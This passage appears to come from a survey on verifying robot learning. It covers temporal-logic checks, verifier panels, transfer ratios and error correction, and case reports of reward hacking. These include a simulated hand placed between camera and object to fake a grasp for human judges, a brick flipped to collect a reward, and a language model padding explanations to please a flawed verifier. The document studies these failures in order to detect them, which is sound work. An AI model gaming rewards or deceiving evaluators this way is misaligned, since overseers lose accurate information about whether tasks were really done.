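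Shukla and colleagues then trained one policy to imitate only the placing rollouts and another to imitate only the dropping ones. In the training scenes, the placing policy placed objects about three times as often as it dropped them, while the dropping policy dropped them about twice as often as it placed them. The placing policy succeeded 46% of the time in those scenes and 54% in new ones, compared with 49% and 51% for the dropping policy. Their success rates were therefore almost no help in identifying which policy was more likely to drop objects.

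### Temporal logic and the satisfaction margin

Temporal logic is a formal language for requirements about order and timing, with operators such as "always" and "eventually". A program can check whether a rollout meets such a requirement. With one version, Signal Temporal Logic, the program also computes a *satisfaction margin*, which is positive if the rollout meets the requirement and negative if it violates it. The size of the margin shows how far the rollout was from the boundary between the two.

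Suppose a robot has to lift a cube before carrying it, never exceed a force limit, and end with the cube at rest in the goal. We can write this as three conditions:

- At every step, the cube has moved at most 2 cm sideways from its starting point, or it is at least 5 cm above the table.
- At every step, the contact force is at most 50 newtons.
- At the last step, the cube is within 2.5 cm of the goal and moves no faster than 3 cm per second.

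For an upper limit, the margin at one step is (limit − value)/limit, so a force of 40 newtons against a 50-newton limit has a margin of (50 − 40)/50 = 0.2. For a lower limit, the margin is (value − limit)/limit, so a height of 7 cm against a 5 cm minimum has a margin of (7 − 5)/5 = 0.4. Dividing by the limit puts newtons and centimetres on a common scale. "Or" takes the higher of two margins, "and" takes the lower, and "always" takes the lowest over the whole rollout.

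| Moment | Sideways movement | Height | Lifting margin | Force | Force margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping | 0 cm | 0 cm | 1.0 | 20 N | 0.6 |
| Lifting | 1 cm | 8 cm | 0.6 | 30 N | 0.4 |
| Carrying | 15 cm | 7 cm | 0.4 | 40 N | 0.2 |
| End | 30 cm | 20 cm | 3.0 | 10 N | 0.8 |

The lowest lifting margin is 0.4 and the lowest force margin is 0.2. If the cube ends 1 cm from the goal and moves at 0.6 cm per second, the last condition has margins of 0.6 for distance and 0.8 for speed, so its margin is 0.6, the lower of the two. The margin for the whole rollout is the lowest of the three conditions' margins, 0.2. The robot passes, and it came closest to failing on the force condition while carrying the cube.

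If the arm hits a shelf on the way with a force of 65 newtons, the force margin drops to −0.3 and the rollout fails, although a final-state predicate would still accept it. If the robot instead drags the cube 15 cm along the table before lifting it, the lifting margin is the higher of −6.5 and −1, so the rollout fails with a margin of −1.

Because the margin depends only on the worst moment, a force of 65 newtons has the same effect whether it lasts for one step or fifty. For some purposes a log of violations is more useful. Wan and colleagues' SafeManip, a set of safety checks for simulated rollouts, records when each violation occurred and how long it lasted. The choice of scale can also change how a rollout ranks against others. Dividing the force margin by 500 instead of 50 would leave every verdict the same but lower the successful rollout's score from 0.2 to 0.02.

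On a real robot, the positions and forces are estimates, and *conformal prediction* is a way to allow for their errors. An engineer compares estimated and true margins on a set of test rollouts and finds, for example, that 95% of the errors are at most 0.25. If the estimated margin on a new rollout is 0.2, the true margin could be as low as −0.05, so the robot may have broken a rule. The 95% figure holds only if new rollouts come from the same source as the test rollouts, and training a policy against the verifier breaks this condition.

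The formula takes little compute to evaluate but must be written carefully. Code-as-Monitor, another system in the survey, has an AI model write the checking code from the task description. The system tests whether the code runs but not whether it matches what the task requires, so a program that runs but checks the wrong cube would pass.

### Learned detectors and human judges

A learned success detector takes camera images and usually an instruction as input. Once trained, it needs only one pass through a neural network per verdict, and it works on real robots and on tasks for which nobody has written rules. SuccessVQA, for example, classifies short clips and combines the results into a verdict for the whole episode. If one positive clip were enough for a positive verdict, the any-moment problem would return, because a long video contains many clips that could be false positives.

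Images also lack information that a simulator would supply. A camera does not measure force, and a gripper can hide the gap between an object and the shelf below it. Unfamiliar robots, objects or camera angles can also cause errors, so a detector needs testing on rollouts like those it will evaluate.

Human judges are the most flexible verifiers. They can notice a spilled drink even if nobody wrote a rule about spills, and Wan and colleagues consider human verdicts the closest to the intended task. But people need time to judge each rollout, and they can disagree. A live supervisor can stop the robot before it does damage but has to watch it constantly.

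The question judges are asked also matters. They can watch two rollouts and choose the better one, which requires no common scale, but one rollout still wins if both robots failed. In reward sketching, a person draws a curve between 0 and 1 over the video to show the robot's progress at each moment. This takes more work but shows where things went wrong. With either method, judges still need to be asked whether the robot did the task.

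### Exploit or legitimate solution

*SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) trained a VLA policy on simulated two-armed tasks, rewarding it only for final success. In one task, the robot had to move a can next to a pot. Every demonstration showed the robot grasping the can, carrying it and putting it down. After reinforcement learning, the policy pushed the can across the table instead. It also learned to push in tasks that required placing one object beside another.

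The success rate on the can task, which counts pushes and grasps together, rose from 28% to 61%. Li and colleagues show example rollouts of pushing but do not report a count. Their report is good evidence that training can produce a method absent from the demonstrations, but it does not establish how often this happens or how much of the improvement came from pushing.

Li and colleagues regard pushing as a more efficient solution the robot discovered. They attribute the discovery to the sparse reward, which was the same for a push as for a grasp and so left the policy free to explore. On this view, the predicate defines the task, and the demonstrations show one way to do it. A verifier that required a grasp would reject a method that works, much as the faucet reward described earlier gave no credit for pushing the handle.

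The opposite view is that the demonstrations are also evidence of what people want. A robot that grasps the can could lift it over a spoon or onto a tray, but pushing requires a clear, smooth path and might tip over an open can and spill it. Li and colleagues tested policies on real robots, but on other tasks, so those tests do not show whether the pushing would work with a real can. If training was meant to teach a general skill at moving objects, the success rate may overstate how much of that skill the robot has learned.

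People can agree about everything the robot did and still disagree about what the task was. If the task is only to get the can next to the pot, the push is a legitimate solution. If the can must stay upright, the specification should limit how far it may tilt at any step. If the robot has to cope with clutter, the test scenes need obstacles, because no rule about a single rollout on an empty table can show whether it does.

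Checking for the harm is usually better than checking the method. The lifting condition in the temporal-logic example would reject every push, including harmless ones. A tilt limit would reject only the pushes that risk a spill, and it would also catch a robot that grasps the can and carries it on its side. But the method sometimes matters in itself, because a person working next to the robot may need to predict how it will move. An unfamiliar method can then be a problem even if the can arrives safely.

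A written specification cannot settle every case because people leave out obvious requirements, such as that a robot putting away a bowl should not break it. Shukla and colleagues prefer placing to dropping for this reason, although their success predicate accepts both. A policy that learned to drop bowls because dropping scored well would be hacking the reward, even though it violated no written rule. On the evidence reported, pushing the can does not appear to be reward hacking, because the stated aim was to move it next to the pot and no harm is apparent.

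That judgment could change if the can were full. Developers can also easily call a strategy a discovery after seeing that it raises the success rate. To guard against this, they can list the forbidden harms before training and show unexpected rollouts to future users who had no part in training the robot.

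## How disagreement between reward and verifier is measured

To check whether a rising training reward reflects real progress, an engineer can save copies of the policy during training, called *checkpoints*, and run each one from the same set of starting scenes. The engineer then scores every rollout with both the training reward and a verifier that was not used in training. Because both scores are for the same rollouts, an easy scene or a lucky grasp cannot by itself explain a disagreement between them.

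Several held-out verifiers, or a *panel*, are better than one if they make different mistakes. The idea comes from language-model research, where *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* used a panel of three strong models from different developers. Every 25 training steps, the models graded answers to 300 test questions. Each question had a rubric, or list of criteria, which the training verifier also used. Wan and colleagues propose the same procedure for robots, with trajectory verifiers on the panel. They note that the necessary simulators and training setups are public, but they found no shared benchmark of how easily policies can exploit different robot verifiers.

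In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) had a language model explain why a program had allowed or blocked a request. They did not need a panel because they could compute exactly which facts had determined each decision. They trained the model with deliberately flawed verifiers and scored every output with the exact check. One flawed verifier tested only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision, so it did not penalize irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant facts, and its training score ended at 0.940 while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. In robotics, a simulator's contact and position data can serve as a similar, though less complete, check.

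### Comparing the scores at each checkpoint

Wan and colleagues suggest taking the rollouts that the training reward passed and reporting the share that the panel rejects. If the reward passes 120 of 200 rollouts and the panel rejects 30 of those, the share is 25%.

The share of accepted rollouts that are failures depends on how often the policy succeeds. Suppose the reward accepts every success and 10% of failures throughout training. When the policy succeeds in 10 of 100 rollouts, the reward accepts 19, of which 9 (47%) are failures. When the policy succeeds in 80, the reward accepts 82, of which only 2 (2%) are failures. The share falls even though the reward still accepts 10% of failures. If the share stays level while success rises, the reward is accepting a growing proportion of failures.

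The rubric study used a more sensitive version, which counts only the credit a policy has gained since the previous checkpoint. With a weak training verifier, the share of new credits that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. A robot version would use the starting scenes that the reward passes now but did not pass at the last checkpoint. It would need several rollouts per scene, because a robot that succeeds half the time will appear to gain and lose scenes by chance.

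Verdicts can also test whether the reward ranks rollouts correctly. The test compares each accepted rollout with each rejected one and counts how often the accepted one has the higher return, with ties counting half. In the earlier hovering example with a completion bonus of 40, a completed task returns 48, hovering returns 64 and leaving the cube alone returns 0. With two successes, one hovering rollout and one untouched cube, the reward ranks two of the four pairs correctly, which is no better than chance. Adding 17 more rollouts in which the robot never touches the cube raises the share of correctly ranked pairs to 95%, although hovering still has a higher return than success. An overall figure therefore needs a breakdown by type of failure.

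Plotting the two average scores against training time shows when they diverge. In the rubric experiments, the training score peaked at or next to the last checkpoint in every run. With the weak verifiers, the panel's score peaked midway through training, so the training score alone gave no reason to stop. A widening gap between the curves is the warning sign if the two scores use comparable scales, but a constant gap may only mean that the panel is stricter.

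All these comparisons treat the panel as correct. To measure the training verifier's own errors, people or a simulator have to label rollouts from the first and last checkpoints by the same standard. A verifier that accepted 5% of failures at first may accept 20% at the end, because the policy now fails in ways that the verifier mistakes for success. Even without training, the error rate depends on the kind of rollout. Wan and colleagues cite GE-Sim 2.0, which tested one verifier on recorded robot videos and on videos of the same tasks generated by a neural network. The verifier's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between the two.

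### Proxy gain that transfers

Wan and colleagues condense the two learning curves into one number, the *proxy gain that transfers*. Let Δproxy be the change in the training score from the first checkpoint to the last, and Δpanel the change in the panel's score over the same period. The measure is

Δpanel / Δproxy

If the training score rises from 0.40 to 0.70 and the panel's score rises from 0.35 to 0.47, the ratio is 0.12/0.30, or 0.4. A ratio of 1 means the panel's score rose as much as the training score, and 0 means the panel's score did not change. A negative ratio means the panel's score fell while the training score rose. If we treat extra candidate actions like extra training, the ratio in the frying-pan experiment from *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* is about −0.06.

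Wan and colleagues describe the ratio as the fraction of the gain that is real. That interpretation requires both scores to measure the same thing on the same scale, as two acceptance rates do. It fails for a progress score and a success rate. For example, a policy that used to stop halfway and now always finishes might raise its progress score from 0.5 to 1 and its success rate from 0 to 1. The ratio would be 2, but the real fraction of a gain cannot exceed 1.

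The ratio is also unstable when the training score has barely moved. If the training score rises from 0.40 to 0.42 and the panel's score rises from 0.35 to 0.38, the ratio is 1.5. If chance had put the final training score at 0.41, the ratio would be 3, and at 0.39 it would be −3. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the change in each score along with the ratio.

A positive ratio can hide an increase in one type of failure. In the drawer experiment described earlier, a reward that accepted only successes and wrong-drawer failures would have gained 21.1 percentage points. A perfect panel would have confirmed only 10.2 of those points, for a ratio of 0.48. That ratio looks like a partial success, but it doesn't show that the robot now opens the wrong drawer more often.

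Training can introduce new harm even when the ratio is 1. Suppose successes rise by 20 points, while violent collisions replace harmless fumbling in another 10% of rollouts. If the reward and the panel count both collisions and fumbling as failures, both gain exactly 20 points. Counting each type of failure at both checkpoints would show the increase in collisions. For wrong-object failures, Luo and colleagues offer a check that engineers can run before training.

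### Correcting for the verifier's errors

Panels make mistakes too, but an engineer who knows how often can correct for them. Let s be the true success rate, f the false positive rate and m the false negative rate. The verifier then accepts a share

a = (1 − m)s + f(1 − s)

of all rollouts, and solving for s gives

s = (a − f)/(1 − f − m)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If a verifier accepts 70% of rollouts, with a 5% false positive rate and a 10% false negative rate, the true success rate is 0.65/0.85, or about 76%. About a quarter of the rejected rollouts are successes, so counting all 30% as failures would overstate the failure rate.

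If the same verifier accepts only 10% of a weak policy's rollouts, the true success rate is about 6%, so the raw figure is too high. With these error rates, the raw figure is too high whenever true success is below one third and too low whenever it is above.

The correction also affects gains, because each real gain of one point raises this verifier's acceptance rate by only 0.85 points. If the panel in the transfer example had these error rates at both checkpoints, its measured gain of 0.12 would correspond to a real gain of about 0.14, and the corrected ratio would be 0.47 instead of 0.4.

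The formula gives a wrong estimate if the verifier's error rates were measured on rollouts unlike the ones being evaluated. Suppose training has raised the false positive rate from 5% to 30%. At an acceptance rate of 70%, the true success rate is 67%, but the formula gives 76% if it still uses the old rate. The same problem arises when an engineer applies the correction only to high-reward rollouts. Any failures among them have already been wrongly given a high reward, so the verifier may be more likely to accept them than other failures.

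A simpler method is to get trusted labels for a random sample of the current policy's rollouts. If the verifier accepts 70 of 100 sampled rollouts and people accept 76, the engineer adds six percentage points to the verifier's acceptance rate for the full set. SureSim, another method in Wan and colleagues' survey, similarly uses a small number of real trials to correct the results of many simulated ones. Wan and colleagues expect that engineers would need to recompute such a correction once the policy has trained further.

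### Sampling error and shared blind spots

Published agreement rates for robot verifiers are usually single numbers, according to Wan and colleagues, although the samples range from a hundred clips to a few thousand rollouts. With 100 rollouts, an acceptance rate of 70% has a 95% interval of about 61% to 79%. After the correction above, the interval for the true success rate is 66% to 87%, even if the verifier's error rates are known exactly. If the 10% false negative rate was estimated from only 50 labelled successes, the actual false negative rate could plausibly be 4% or 20%, and the corrected success rate would then be 71% or 87%.

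Small samples affect the transfer ratio even more. Suppose the panel's scores of 0.35 and 0.47 are acceptance rates from 100 independent rollouts at each checkpoint. The 95% interval for the gain runs from about −1 to 25 percentage points, so the data are compatible with no real improvement. With 1,000 rollouts at each checkpoint, the interval runs from about 8 to 16 points.

Comparing the reward with the panel takes fewer rollouts if both score the same ones. Suppose the reward accepts 82 of 100 rollouts and the panel accepts 70, with 14 accepted only by the reward and 2 only by the panel. The difference of 12 points has a margin of error of about 7.5 points. If they had scored separate sets of 100 rollouts, the margin would be nearly 12.

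More rollouts from one policy cannot show how much a second training run would differ. The rubric study had enough compute for only one training run per configuration, so its intervals reflect the choice of test questions but not variation between training runs.

More rollouts do not help if the panel members make the same mistakes. Three verifiers that each accept 10% of failures would all accept the same failure 0.1% of the time if their errors were independent, but 10% of the time if the same camera angle caused all their errors. The rubric study gives some evidence that language models often share errors in this way. Its weak training verifier gave about seven times as many incorrect credits as the strong one, but the two made each type of mistake in almost the same proportions. For example, both often accepted an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. The study does not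 rule out that its panel makes some of the same mistakes.

A panel can also miss faults that its question doesn't cover. The three judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when they used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when they compared the answers without a rubric. The rubrics mostly gave credit for what an answer included, and the trained model's answers had become more complete but also wordier and less accurate. Similarly, three verifiers that check whether a can is next to a pot may all accept a can lying on its side in a puddle.

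A robot panel should therefore vary both the evidence its members use and the criteria they apply. It might combine the simulator's contact forces, a second camera and a person who judges whether they would be happy with the robot's work. Engineers also have to keep the panel's scores out of decisions about the policy. An engineer who picks the best of 50 checkpoints by panel score has started to optimize against the panel and needs a fresh verifier for the final evaluation.

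### Misspecification or failed learning

When a panel rejects most of a trained policy's rollouts, the reward may be wrong, or the learning algorithm may have failed to optimize a sound one. To tell which, the engineer can compute the return of a demonstration of the intended behaviour from the same starting scene under the training reward, and compare it with the return of the learned behaviour.

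In the hovering example, the demonstration has a lower return than hovering when the bonus is 40, so the reward is misspecified. When the bonus is 100, the demonstration has the higher return, so the reward ranks the two correctly and the policy hovers because the algorithm has not found the better behavior.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) recommends a more careful comparison, between the undesirable rollout and a copy changed just enough to remove the undesirable behaviour. If the original has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole. The minimal change keeps other differences, such as a human demonstrator's slower movements, out of the comparison. For the hovering robot, a simulator could replay the learned rollout until the cube is near the goal, then move the cube to the goal.

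The driving study also compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine published rewards it could test gave the crash a higher score. Of eight studies that added shaping terms to their rewards, only three reported the return of their trained policies. Without the return, a reader cannot tell whether a policy crashes because crashing scores higher or because the algorithm optimized the reward badly.

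The test has limits. A demonstration may score below a failure because it is clumsy, so the engineer should use the best one available. If a demonstration scores above the learned failure, the reward ranks that pair correctly, but another failure may score higher than the demonstration. A learned reward model may also score a human-operated demonstration too low just because the motion is unlike its training data.

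Comparing single rollouts also ignores risk. The driving study therefore calculates how likely success must be for an attempt to have a higher expected reward than doing nothing. Suppose a robot receives 10 for putting a glass away, −5 for breaking it and 0 for leaving it alone. An attempt has a positive expected reward whenever the chance of success exceeds one third, so a policy that maximises reward could break almost two glasses for every one it puts away. The penalty for breaking a glass would have to rise to 990 to require a 99% chance of success. By the same calculation, even the strictest of the nine driving rewards favoured driving with a crash rate 2,000 times that estimated for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds.

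### Evaluating a reward without training

Comparing whole reward functions can reveal problems that a few demonstrations miss. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) argue that training a policy and watching it can mislead, because a good reward looks bad if the algorithm fails to optimize it, and a bad one looks good if its errors don't matter in the test scenes. Suppose a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The robot chooses A, as the user wants, until A becomes unavailable, and then it chooses C instead of B.

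Their EPIC distance compares a candidate reward with a reference reward directly. It has to ignore potential-based shaping, which changes the numbers but not the best policy. EPIC first replaces each reward R(s, a, s′), for taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here E is an average over randomly drawn actions A and states S and S′. If R contains a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), the first expression in the brackets contributes −γΦ(s′) and the second contributes +Φ(s), which cancel the shaping term. The remaining averages of Φ cancel each other. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 for perfectly opposed rewards.

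Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits regret, which cannot exceed

16 · K · ‖R‖ · D/(1 − γ)

where D is the distance, ‖R‖ measures the typical size of the reference reward, and K reflects how well the chosen transitions cover the behaviour of the optimal policies. If an optimal policy makes some transition 1,000 times as often as it appears in the chosen set, K is at least 1,000. The bound is loose even with perfect coverage. At a discount of 0.95, a correlation of 0.995 gives a distance of 0.05 and allows a regret of 16‖R‖, when receiving ‖R‖ at every step forever would add up to only 20‖R‖.

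Gleave and colleagues demonstrated the coverage problem with a reward they called Mirage, for a simulated point that must get around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. On transitions from an expert policy, which never goes near that spot, Mirage's distance from the true reward was only 0.00005, while a good learned reward's was 0.034. Yet policies trained on Mirage had a return of about −30, compared with −5 for those trained on the true reward. Mixing in random actions raised Mirage's distance to 0.40, revealing the mismatch.

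Another problem with using EPIC on learned reward models is that its averages include impossible transitions, such as a cube jumping from the table to a shelf in one step. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that learned rewards are inaccurate for such transitions, because nothing like them appears in the training data. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related problem of having few sampled transitions. For manipulation, the bigger obstacle is usually that EPIC needs a true reward for every transition as its reference, and a verifier that judges whole rollouts does not supply one.

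The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* needs only a person's preferences between rollouts. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, define it as

(P − Q)/√[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only by the reward, and Y is the number tied only by the person. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

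In their example, a successful drive returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise crashes averages 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably prefer staying parked. If so, the reward and the person agree on five of the six pairs that these four options form, and the rank correlation coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

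Ties can lower the coefficient even when a reward never ranks a failure above a success. Suppose a person ranks a success first, a near miss second and an untouched cube third. A sparse reward ties the two failures, so its coefficient is 0.82. The rollouts in each pair must begin from the same state, or the same distribution of states, because shaping can otherwise reverse their order.

The coefficient weighs every pair equally, but optimization favors the rollouts with the highest scores. In the earlier regret example, one failure in 1,000 rollouts had the highest score of all. If a person ranked that failure last and the other 999 rollouts in the same order as the reward, the coefficient would still be 0.996. Muslimani and colleagues recommend collecting varied rollouts, for instance from policies partly trained on different rewards. In their small grid-world, 12 rollouts gave nearly the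 same results as 1,200, but a robot arm can fail in many more ways.

Evidence that the coefficient helps people is encouraging but limited. In the grid-world, 11 practitioners picked the better of two rewards 65% of the time without it and 93% with it. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), another 11 practitioners tuned eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. The resulting policies landed on the pad 63% of the time (standard error 18 points) for the six people who saw the coefficient and 20% of the time (standard error 20 points) for the five who did not. The same study adapted the coefficient into a training objective for reward models. A model trained this way needs to be evaluated on preferences that were not used to train it.

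An engineer can also construct failures instead of waiting for a policy to produce them. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues gave each flawed verifier pairs of explanations whose true quality they knew. The verifier that ignored padding preferred the worse explanation in 21% of pairs. Verifiers with random noise did so in up to 31%, but the noise diluted what the model learned and did not teach it to pad, so the direction of the errors mattered as well as their number. This test, combined with a short trial measuring how often the reward hit its maximum, predicted what kind of damage training would do, though the amount varied between setups. For a robot, the constructed rollouts could include hovering near the goal, dropping the object and picking up the wrong one.

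## Case reports and experiments with reward code

Many dense rewards for simulated robots are short programs that read positions, speeds and contacts from the simulator and return a number. Engineers used to write this code by hand, and language models now write some of it. Anyone can inspect the code, but its mistakes often show up only after a policy has trained on it.

### The flipped brick

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. When only a finished stack brought a reward, the arm never learned the task from an ordinary start. Popov and colleagues therefore rewarded the earlier stages as well:

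| Stage | What the code checks | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Distance from the gripper to the brick | 0 to 0.125 |
| Grasping | The brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Carrying | Distance from the grasped brick to the other brick | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Stacking | One brick sits on the other | 1 |

The arm learned to stack when the reward included all four stages, but with a simpler version that had no reward for carrying, it learned only to grasp the brick.

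While designing these rewards, Popov and colleagues found that one policy collected the grasping reward by flipping the brick over, because the code used the wrong reference point on the brick. The grasping test never checks whether the fingers hold anything. It relies on the assumption that a brick 3 cm above the table must be in the gripper, which is reasonable only if the code measures the height at a suitable point. For example, if the code measured the height of one end of a 6 cm brick, standing the brick on its other end would raise the measured point to 6 cm, although the brick would still rest on the table. Measuring the brick's lowest point would prevent this.

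Popov and colleagues published a video of the failure but do not describe how they noticed it. A low return would have shown that the robot was not stacking, but someone had to watch it to learn why. A policy that collects the grasping reward at every step earns at most 37.5 per episode, whether it holds the brick or has merely flipped it. Even holding the brick right beside its destination earns at most 75, and they found that policies with an average return above 100 stacked reliably.

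They describe two other failures. In one, the rewards for reaching and grasping led to a grip unsuitable for stacking. In the other, the robot kept hold of the brick because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. Suppose 100 steps remain and placing the brick takes five steps without any reward. Holding on earns 25, while a successful placement earns 95. If a failed attempt earns nothing, trying to place the brick earns more on average only when it succeeds more than 26% of the time. Below that rate, the robot does better by holding on, like the hovering robot with a large completion bonus.

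Popov and colleagues also trained policies without the intermediate rewards. They started each training episode partway through a rollout by a controller that could already do the task, so the arm often began close to success. All of these policies learned to stack within a million steps, using only the reward for a finished stack. This method removes the loopholes in the intermediate rewards, but it requires a person or a controller that can already do at least part of the task.

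### The hand in front of the camera

Another early case involved human judges instead of reward code. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a neural network to predict which of two short clips a person would prefer. The network gives each step a reward, and the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

exp(R₁)/[exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

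where R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards for the two clips. If R₁ is higher by 2, the probability is 88%. The policy trains on the predicted reward while people continue to compare new clips of its behaviour.

The method can work well where code is awkward to write. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same research, the team spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip, and the resulting backflip was less elegant.

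The post also describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. OpenAI addressed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth. The post includes an animation of the trick but does not explain how anyone discovered it.

Even careful evaluators could have made this mistake, because the video lacked the information they needed. Longer clips might have helped if the hand moved away and left the object behind. In their main experiments, Christiano and colleagues used clips of only one to two seconds. They also removed penalties for high motor torque from their simulated tasks, because a person watching a video cannot see torque. In a simulator, a check for contact between the fingers and the object would have exposed the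 fake grasp.

New comparisons during training correct some errors in the reward network, but not those that come from the evaluators' own misjudgments. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start, some agents playing the video game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so their rallies went on almost indefinitely. Comparing clips of the new behaviour can teach the network that such rallies are undesirable. But if evaluators mistake a hand in front of an object for a grasp, each new comparison reinforces the error.

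Like other case reports, these show that a policy can find a loophole in a reward, but not how often this happens. Nobody counted how many rewards the teams tried or how many policies exploited them. Engineers can also report only the failures they notice, and a policy that grips an object slightly too hard is easier to miss than one that flips a brick.

### Two sets of rewards for Meta-World

Even without a loophole, the return from a dense reward can be a poor guide to success. The Meta-World benchmark described earlier has had two sets of dense rewards, which *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) calls V1 and V2. The designers of V1 wrote a reward for picking up and placing an object, then adapted it to the other tasks. On pick-and-place, the V1 reward starts slightly below zero and reaches about 1,200 per step at success, while the V2 reward starts at zero and reaches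 10.

At some point V2 overwrote V1 in the benchmark's software, and researchers then compared results from the two versions. A total return of 1,200 could come from a single successful step under V1 but would take at least 120 steps under V2. Even within V2, a robot that fails can collect a higher return than one that succeeds. Over 200 steps, a robot that receives 4 per step without finishing the task collects 800, while one that receives 1 per step for 150 steps and then completes the task collects 650. Meta-World therefore evaluates policies by their success rate, which comes from a separate test of each task's goal.

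The choice of reward still affects the success rate, because the policy learns from it. McLean and colleagues trained three neural-network designs for learning many tasks at once, Soft Modularization, PaCo and MOORE, with both sets of rewards. The table gives their success rates in percent:

| Method | 10 tasks, V1 | 10 tasks, V2 | 50 tasks, V1 | 50 tasks, V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.4 | 84.9 | 60.6 | 65.8 |
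| PaCo | 26.2 | 73.6 | 18.6 | 58.4 |
| MOORE | 61.4 | 83.2 | 61.2 | 65.3 |

Hendawy and colleagues (2024) reported 88.7% for MOORE on the ten tasks and 71.8% for Soft Modularization, an apparent lead of 17 points. The Soft Modularization figure matches its result under V1, but MOORE was trained on V2. When McLean and colleagues trained both on V2, Soft Modularization scored slightly higher.

McLean and colleagues attribute the lower success rates under V1 to rewards whose size varies widely between tasks, which makes it much harder for these methods to learn to predict future reward. The low rates are not evidence of reward hacking. A standard algorithm's prediction error was much lower under V2. MAML, which adapts to new tasks and learns in a different way, did about equally well with both sets of rewards. The new release of Meta-World includes both sets, so researchers can choose one and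 report which they used.

### Language models that write reward code

*Text2Reward* showed that a language model can write dense rewards. *Eureka* (2023) adds an automated search. The language model receives the simulator's code and a description of the task, and writes several reward functions. Eureka trains a policy on each and scores the policies with a fitness function, such as the success rate. It then adds the best reward function and its results to the prompt, and the model writes another batch. After a fixed number of rounds, Eureka returns the best reward function found.

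This search can discard a reward that leads a robot to flip a brick or hover near the goal, because the resulting policy fails the success test. The test does not filter out rewards whose policies pass it in an undesirable way. It is also no longer fully independent, because the search uses it to choose among rewards.

In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tried to catch undesirable methods by adding a model that can interpret images. Their Reward Design Agent uses GPT-5 to divide an instruction into subtasks and write reward functions for them. After a policy has trained on each function, GPT-5 examines images and reward values from three of the policy's rollouts, scores every subtask as 0, 0.5 or 1, and explains what went wrong. The program keeps the reward function with the highest average score, and GPT-5 revises the subtasks and code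 for the next round.

Lee and colleagues compared four kinds of reward on 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and four tasks from HumanoidBench, which simulates a humanoid robot. The four were the benchmarks' sparse success rewards, the benchmark designers' dense rewards, rewards generated by the team's own version of Eureka, and rewards generated by the Reward Design Agent. Both methods used GPT-5 with the same instructions and training budget, but Eureka received only numerical results and no images. Each search ran for five rounds, with four reward functions per round on ManiSkill and eight on HumanoidBench. Each task had three training runs with different random seeds.

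Lee and colleagues measured the policies' success rate with each benchmark's own test. They also measured what they call the alignment rate, which is how closely the robot followed the instruction. GPT-4.1 rated five videos of each policy from 1 to 5, four times per video, and they converted the average to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reward | ManiSkill success | ManiSkill rating | HumanoidBench success | HumanoidBench rating |
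|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, sparse | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Human, dense | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

On the tabletop tasks, both searches produced policies that usually succeeded and usually followed the instruction. These tasks are short, and many offer few undesirable ways to succeed. The Reward Design Agent's slightly higher average success rate came entirely from PlugCharger, in which the robot inserts a charger into a socket. Its policies succeeded at that task 67% of the time, and Eureka's never did. On the other 11 tasks, Eureka averaged 95% and the Reward Design Agent 92%.

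One task suggests that policies can also succeed at tabletop manipulation without following instructions well. When the robot had to lift a peg and stand it upright, Eureka's policies and those trained on the human-written dense reward always succeeded, but Eureka's had a rating of only 0.46, compared with 0.96 for the others. Lee and colleagues do not explain the difference, so it could reflect a strange way of raising the peg or a mistake by the judge.

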